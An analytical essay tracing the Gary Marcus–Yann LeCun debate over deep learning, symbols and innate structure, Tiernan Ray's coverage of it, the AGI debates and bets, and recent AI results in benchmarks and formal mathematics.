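The remaining parallel, the ladder, is very close, but it is poor evidence of borrowing because both men presented the image as an old saying. Marcus introduced it in 2012 as a paraphrase of "an old parable", and LeCun and a co-author described a version with a tree as an "old AI adage" in an essay a few months before the interview.

LeCun had also been criticising his own field for years. In 2015 he gave a conference keynote called "What's Wrong With Deep Learning?". At a lecture in November 2017, six weeks before Marcus published his critique, he described the machine-learning paradigm as incomplete, according to Vodrahalli's notes, *The Power and Limits of Deep Learning and AI* (2017). When TNW covered one of his Twitter arguments with Marcus in November 2018, it quoted him as saying that "we are missing something".

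Marcus has better evidence outside the table. In 2019, he argued that language models lacked any robust representation of how events unfold, and LeCun accused him of "fighting a rear-guard battle". In February 2020, Marcus urged researchers to spend less time on word prediction and more on "cognitive models", meaning internal models of the world that a system can update and reason with. By 2022, LeCun was saying something very similar. In his June paper, LeCun disclaims priority for almost all its ideas and cites Marcus and Davis's book, but only for the view that deep learning needs added circuitry for symbols. He had called Marcus's 2018 paper "mostly wrong", and it would have been fair to add a sentence saying which parts he now accepted.

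### Marcus's reply to Ray

Ray's second interview, *AI critic Gary Marcus* (2022), came out in October. Its headline gives Marcus's claim that LeCun "is finally coming around to the things I said years ago".

Marcus said he and LeCun agreed that scaling alone won't produce general intelligence, and that reinforcement learning won't either, because a system first has to understand the world. He said they also agreed that large language models are impressive but unreliable, and that machines need common sense and models of how things work. "In a different world, LeCun and I would be allies," he said.

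Asked where he and LeCun differed, Marcus first said he thought symbolic tools still offered a much better way to generalise under distribution shift. He conceded that nobody knew how to learn symbolic models, and that LeCun's best hope of progress was in working out how to do so. In a paper on containers, Marcus and Davis had written a logical account of why, for example, coffee runs out of a cup with holes in it. Marcus told Ray he thought the theory framed the problem but wasn't right, and that LeCun had no working alternative.

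Ray went easier on Marcus than he had on LeCun. He had asked LeCun how anyone would benchmark his system, but he called Marcus's 2018 critique "a wonderful article" and never asked him for an example of a hybrid system that did what LeCun's could not. Ray also failed to correct another false claim. Marcus complained that LeCun believed he wanted to throw deep learning away, and had "again made that error" in the September interview. In Ray's own transcript, LeCun says that people like Marcus want to "add symbolic reasoning on top of neural nets", which means keeping the nets. Marcus's complaint comes shortly before Ray's apology for not checking facts.

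### Learned or built in?

The other disagreement, over innateness, dated from when the two men were on friendlier terms. On 5 October 2017 they debated at the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness event *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, moderated by the philosopher David Chalmers. Marcus's ten candidates for built-in structure included objects, causality, places, paths and translational invariance, the assumption that an object stays the same when it moves. LeCun answered that none of the ten had to be innate, including translational invariance, which is provided by convolution, his own most famous contribution.

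Marcus called this "the great irony" when he spoke to Ray. After the debate, he had reported finding a 1989 paper in which LeCun wrote that generalisation improves as the amount of built-in knowledge increases.

LeCun's answer is that structure is a "necessary evil", according to See (2018), who moderated a discussion between him and the linguist Christopher Manning at Stanford. LeCun argued that the brain has no built-in convolution, yet it learns the same edge detectors as a convolutional network. He said a network without built-in convolution would work just as well but take longer to train, and that convolution itself might be obsolete within ten years.

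The claim about longer training is too strong. In the copying task, an ordinary network trained only on even numbers never learns to copy the last digit, however long it trains. LeCun could reply that a child's experience is far more varied than a list of even numbers. That is plausible, but it would mean the learning comes from varied data rather than longer training, and a machine may not always have such data.

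By 2022 LeCun's own design had a fair amount of built-in structure. It has separate modules for perception, memory, action and prediction, and a hard-wired cost function that plays the role of pain and hunger. He told Ray that a learning system needs "the right prior, the right architecture, the right structure". In Noema that summer, Marcus asked why anyone would accept that much built-in structure and then "draw the line precisely at symbol manipulation".

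LeCun's fullest answer to Marcus is *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, an essay he wrote with the philosopher Jacob Browning. They agree that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols, but deny that engineers have to build in that ability. In their view, people invented symbols to coordinate with one another, as they invented maps and rituals, and each person learns to use them through general learning abilities. They argue that a machine could learn the same way, and that forcing all its reasoning through a symbolic module would only create a bottleneck. They add that hybrids of neural networks and symbolic systems had existed since the 1980s and had often done worse than plain networks.

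This is a serious position, and Ray's readers got only a sentence or two of it. But Browning and LeCun also give Marcus less credit than he deserves. They write that, in his view, a system that starts without symbols will never have them, but his 2001 book had left open whether people learn symbol manipulation. Marcus replied in Noema that a system that learns to use symbols is still a hybrid. He added that infants pick up abstract patterns long before anyone teaches them algebra or ritual, a point that Browning and LeCun don't address.

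Both sides cited AI failures that now look dated. Browning and LeCun described an image generator that drew a pink beagle when asked for a beagle in a pink harness. Marcus pointed to Minerva, a Google model that had trouble multiplying four-digit numbers. Current models can do such multiplication, but when they do it by running a program, both sides can again claim the success.

### LeCun after Meta

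LeCun became more critical of language models after the interviews. In 2022 he told Ray that language model enthusiasts were "not wrong", because the models might form part of an intelligent system. In April 2024 The Next Web (2024) quoted him calling them "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end" on the way to human-level intelligence.

LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025, and discussed his departure and the limits of language models in the Financial Times' *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*. He is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs and remains a professor at New York University. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that the company has raised over $1 billion to develop world models. In the lecture, on 1 April 2026, he argued that the AI agents everyone was talking about mostly cannot predict the consequences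 of their actions, so they are a poor and possibly dangerous way to choose actions.

The money shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that JEPA will work. LeCun's 2022 paper described language models as capable of only "very limited forms" of reasoning, and they have since become much better at it than the paper suggested they could. In LeCun and Manyika, he explains this by saying that systems which generate many candidate answers and select the best are "no longer pure LLMs". He regards this as a primitive kind of search, and thinks machines should search among abstract representations instead of strings of words. He may be right that his method is better. But if every improved language model counts as something else, his prediction that language models are a dead end becomes very hard to test, much as Bengio's broad definition made it hard to say what deep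 learning couldn't do.

Marcus still wants credit for his ideas. When LeCun asked on LinkedIn which of them he was supposed to have adopted, Marcus answered with an open letter that covered the whole history, from the infant experiments to the 2017 debate. He pointed out that JEPA's separate modules are innate structure. He also cited AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system that combines a language model with a symbolic reasoner, as a success for hybrids. He wrote that his larger proposals from 2001, including explicit operations over variables and some innate knowledge, "remain speculative" and that he stands by all of them.

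## How Ray connected the dispute to artificial general intelligence

Marcus and Vincent Boucher organised two sequels to the Montreal debate, in 2020 and 2022, and Ray covered both for ZDNET. The first debate was partly about what to call deep learning, but by the third the subject was whether any current approach could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can handle the full range of human intellectual tasks.

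Montreal.AI's programme for the 2020 event lists Ray's report, "AI Debate 2: Night of a thousand AI scholars", under 23 December, the date of the event. Marcus moderated online, sixteen scholars spoke, and Bengio did not attend, so nobody had the job of answering Marcus. In the text that the Michael Dukakis Institute reposted, Ray goes from talk to talk and adds little of his own. Judea Pearl called deep learning a "goldmine" and proposed a causal engine to answer the questions "What is?", "What if?" and "If only?". A doctor asks "what if" when deciding whether to give a drug, and "if only" when wondering whether a patient who died without it would have lived. Some speakers still held views far from Marcus's. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, called his talk "Reinforcement Learning is the Computational Theory of Intelligence".

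### Ray's impasse

In his October 2022 introduction to *AI critic Gary Marcus*, Ray wrote that a bigger issue than either Marcus or LeCun was that "AI is at an impasse, with no clear direction" towards the intelligence the field had always sought. Three years earlier, he had treated Marcus's quarrel with Bengio largely as a dispute over terminology and history.

Ray presented the impasse as a fact, based on the views of two critics. LeCun had just published a paper with "A Path" in its title, so he thought there was a way forward. Marcus made a milder claim than Ray, saying that researchers had mostly explored "one little tiny corner" of the possible designs and that the corner was "not quite working". Researchers who trusted in scaling would have denied that there was an impasse, and Ray interviewed none of them for the piece.

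He also put it to Marcus that both critics thought current systems were not even a beginning of intelligence. Marcus declined to argue over the word and spoke of adaptive intelligence instead. That was sensible, because Ray's question makes it easy to confuse three claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | Where the two critics stood in 2022 | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Current systems are not intelligent | Ray ascribed it to both; Marcus wouldn't argue over the word | A definition, then performance on unfamiliar problems |
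| Scaling alone will not produce AGI | Both agreed | What bigger models of the same design can and can't do |
| AGI requires built-in symbol manipulation | Marcus leaned towards it; LeCun disagreed | Comparisons of systems with and without symbolic parts |

Most of Marcus's examples are mistakes by existing models. They are some evidence about scaling, at least if the mistakes persist as models grow. They are much weaker evidence for using symbols, since LeCun could cite the same mistakes as a reason to build a world model.

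### The AGI Debate of December 2022

"AI Debate 3: The AGI Debate" took place on 23 December 2022, about three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *An epic AI Debate*, Marcus (2022) recommends "Tiernan Ray's 8,000 word account at ZDNet" as the closest thing to a complete summary.

Ray described AGI as a machine that integrates many reasoning abilities at close to human level. Ben Goertzel, who helped coin the term, wanted the definition to include imagination and "open-ended growth". Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, preferred an economic definition. Speakers agreed that AGI had not arrived, but they didn't all define it the same way.

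Marcus opened with a joking history of AI in which the mood finally turned against the enthusiasts in late 2022. His evidence included LeCun's September interview with Ray. Ray mentioned only in passing that Marcus was using his reporting to support his case.

Marcus then named four unsolved elements of cognition: abstraction, reasoning, compositionality and factuality. Compositionality means working out what a whole means from its parts and their arrangement, which is how people tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". He showed GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, failing at all four. On factuality, he argued that deep learning programs don't maintain a model of the world from which to draw conclusions.

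Noam Chomsky made a more sweeping objection, that language models had a flaw no amount of data would remedy because they "make no distinction between possible and impossible languages". Chomsky thinks children could never normally acquire a language that, for example, forms questions by reversing every word of the sentence, so a machine that learned it as easily as English would tell us little about children. But this is mainly an objection to language models as a theory of the human mind, and being able to learn more languages than we can doesn't put a machine further from AGI.

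Dileep George, a DeepMind researcher, asked the audience to guess the year of the Hindenburg disaster. The answer, 1937, surprises people because the first aeroplane flew in 1903 and one had crossed the Atlantic non-stop by 1919. Airships kept getting more impressive long after the better technology existed, and George thought large language models might be like them. The analogy shows that visible progress can mislead, but we can't know whether it fits language models until someone finds a better technology.

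According to Marcus, only Clune and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a deep learning pioneer, were notably more optimistic about current techniques. Marcus had co-organised the event, so that ratio is weak evidence of opinion in the field. Ray praised the wider range of professions on the programme, which included a Canadian member of parliament, but he didn't ask whether views on scaling were equally varied.

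### Clune's question

New Savanna's *ZDNET's report on AI Debate 3* (2022) reproduces a question from Ray's article that Clune asked at the debate. Clune asked whether ChatGPT had fewer flaws than GPT-3, and GPT-3 fewer than its predecessors. If so, "the same playbook, just scaled up" had fixed those flaws, so why stop now and add more structure?

George replied that scaling would bring more impressive results, but he didn't agree that the flaws were fewer. He added that many algorithms improve with scale and that what matters is how efficiently they do so. A simple formula shows why. Suppose a model's error rate falls with computing power *C* as

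error = k · C^(−α)

Halving the error then means multiplying the computing power, *C*, by 2^(1/α), which is 4 if α is 0.5 and 1,024 if α is 0.1. Even if Clune was right that every model was better than the last, George could also be right that the method would become unaffordable before it reached AGI.

Yejin Choi, who studies common sense in AI, said ChatGPT was no larger than the biggest GPT-3 model and had improved because of a huge amount of human feedback, on which OpenAI was rumoured to have spent over $10 million. Ray wrote that she "rejected the notion ChatGPT is better", which isn't quite what he quotes her as saying. She called it "better trained" and denied that size was the reason. She also doubted that anyone knew how many strange cases remained.

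Marcus warned of "premature closure", meaning that the field might settle on an answer that seems to work but is wrong. His warning is a reason to fund other approaches, but it doesn't address whether the flaws were disappearing.

Choi's reply has held up best. Developers have since improved their models with tools and new kinds of training as well as by making them larger, so "scaling alone" describes almost nobody's method. This supports Marcus's criticism of scaling but weakens his case for symbols, because so much of what developers added was more learning. Clune's approach also went beyond size, since he wanted AI systems to discover their own architectures and learning algorithms and generate their own training environments.

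### A 30% chance by 2030

In Ray's report, as quoted by New Savanna, Clune also put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 30%, defining AGI as AI "capable of doing more than 50% of economically valuable human work". He thought this possible "within the current paradigm". Marcus answered, "I'll take your bet."

Ray reported no stakes. At Clune's odds, Clune would put up $30 against Marcus's $70. If *p* is the probability of AGI by the deadline, Marcus's expected gain in dollars is

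30(1 − p) − 70p = 30 − 100p

which is positive whenever *p* is below 0.3. So Marcus committed himself only to thinking that Clune's figure was too high.

The bet is also a lopsided test of the two men, since Clune himself gave AGI only a 30% chance of arriving in time. Suppose Marcus's estimate was 5%. If 2030 passes without AGI, Marcus will have given that outcome 95% and Clune 70%, a small difference. If AGI arrives, Clune will have given it six times the probability that Marcus did. Ray's wording also leaves the deadline unclear, since he has Clune saying "by 2030" and Marcus accepting a bet about "in 2030".

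The Remote Labor Index comes closer to Clune's definition than most benchmarks. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported that the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

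The index's 41.3% and Clune's 50% measure different things. The index covers remote freelance projects, which leave out nursing, cooking and building work, along with much of what office workers do between well-defined projects. It also counts projects, whereas Clune was talking about a share of all economically valuable work. A model could pass 50% on the index and still be unable to do half the work in the economy. Still, the score rose sixteenfold in thirteen months, which is hard to reconcile with a technology nearing its limits.

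### What Marcus predicted in between

Marcus told Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, that large language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". Marcus (2025) wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into an idea he had long thought unlikely to succeed, and that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. It had not done so by February 2025, but Clune's forecast also implied that AGI would not arrive by then.

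Later in 2025 he took up a study in which Apple researchers tested reasoning models on puzzles, among them the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. To move *n* discs, you move the top *n* − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the *n* − 1 back on top. The number of moves is therefore

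M(n) = 2 · M(n − 1) + 1 = 2^n − 1

or 255 for eight discs. In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, Marcus pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved the problem with AI in 1957, and concluded that the chances of models like Claude reaching AGI "seem truly remote".

He admitted that this argument has a weakness, since many people also go wrong with eight discs. He answered that we invented computers to do such things for us. That answer seems to help his opponents, because a model that loses its place while writing out 255 moves can still write the short program that produces them, as a person would.

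Marcus is not a sceptic about AGI itself. At an event in December 2025, he argued that AGI could deliver the revolution that language models had promised but probably never would, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025).

### A network and a proof checker

A much harder test has since come from mathematics. A polytope is a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions, such as a cube. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts explains the problem as one of walking along a polytope's edges. The diameter is the smallest number of edges that is enough to get from any corner to any other. Warren Hirsch proposed in 1957 that a shape with *n* flat sides in *d* dimensions has a diameter of at most *n* − *d*. For a cube this gives 6 − 3 = 3, which is correct. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its diameter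 exceeded the limit by only about 5%. Researchers then asked whether the diameter is always at most some polynomial in *n* and *d*, perhaps one much larger than *n* − *d*.

*OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI released an internal model's disproof of the conjecture on 24 November 2026, with proofs checked in Lean. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) adds that AI has produced major results in all areas of mathematics, many of them on questions Kalai had posed or studied himself.

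The result bears directly on whether current systems are intelligent, at least in Marcus's adaptive sense, because the model could not have looked up an answer that nobody had. It is weaker evidence about the role of symbols, because Lean is itself a symbolic system.

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. It is symbol manipulation in Marcus's sense, and pairing it with a neural network looks a lot like the hybrid that David Ferrucci, who led IBM's Watson project, described at the 2022 debate. Ferrucci's hybrid uses a language model to generate hypotheses and a causal model to reason about them.

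Such a symbolic checker could turn an unreliable network into a reliable system. In a hypothetical example, a network gets each step of a 500-step proof right 99% of the time, so its chance of producing a flawless proof is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. If a checker rejects every wrong step and the network gets up to three independent attempts at each one, the chance of getting through all 500 steps rises to about 99.95%.

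Whether that happened depends on how OpenAI used Lean. If Lean only checked the finished argument, the network found the disproof and Lean gave people a reason to trust it, as it does for human mathematicians' proofs. If the network used Lean's error messages to revise each step, both contributed to finding the disproof. Lean may also have supplied the rewards during training. When OpenAI released an earlier batch of proofs in October, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the company hadn't said whether the model wrote its proofs in one go or in an iterative process with Lean. He thought the system might be "a legitimate step toward AGI", or just a clever use of Lean with no generality.

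He was right to ask, and the October batch offers one clue. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), not all the manuscripts have Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that some of those without "could have issues". So the model can write research mathematics that Lean has never checked, but people have less reason to trust that work. We would learn much more by running the same model on the same problems with and without Lean.

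The disproof supports the modest version of Marcus's thesis, that networks work better with symbolic tools alongside them. It doesn't show that networks need symbols built into them, and it counts somewhat against that view. A network, not Lean, had to invent all or at least most of the strange polytope. It then had to lay out a long argument full of variables and nested cases, which Marcus thought in 2018 that deep learning had no natural way to handle.

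### Marcus after the Riemann proof

Four days before the Hirsch result, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for the prime numbers. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called this "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that it wasn't AGI. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and it depended on the proof checker Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics built by people over years. Few other fields can check answers this way, and Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that mathematics would gain more than other fields. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which didn't lead to much outside chess.

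Marcus's point about checking is strong, but his point about Alpöge is weaker than it looks. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus also argues that AGI wouldn't have needed a human guide, but plenty of human mathematicians need one. He called the proof, at 250,000 pages, "hardly elegant". Within days, *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000.

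The comparison with Deep Blue fits Lean better than it fits Claude. Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write software and do freelance work. The jump on the Remote Labor Index came in a field with no formal checker.

In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) mocks people who say that language models only repeat their training data, but his joke doesn't address the argument about symbols. Critics coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021 for language models, which they thought strung words together without understanding. Many readers missed the joke and scolded Aaronson for insulting the models.

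Those who credit scaling can answer Marcus by asking Clune's question again. Lean and mathlib had existed for years without proving the Riemann hypothesis, and then the network changed. This is a good argument that better networks were necessary, but it doesn't show they were sufficient, since nobody could have trusted a proof of that length without Lean.

Marcus has meanwhile shifted much of his case to the risks and finances of generative AI. In September, *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) urged a public boycott because the leading companies had no serious plan for the risks. In November, *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) conceded that one could argue the models were getting more reliable, but said they might not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. That could be true even if Clune wins the bet, because a technology can do half the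 world's work and still lose money for its investors. Marcus also still has plenty of evidence that the models are unreliable. Even Fable 5.2 fell short of a professional on almost 59% of its freelance projects, and clients have no automatic checker like Lean to reject the bad ones.
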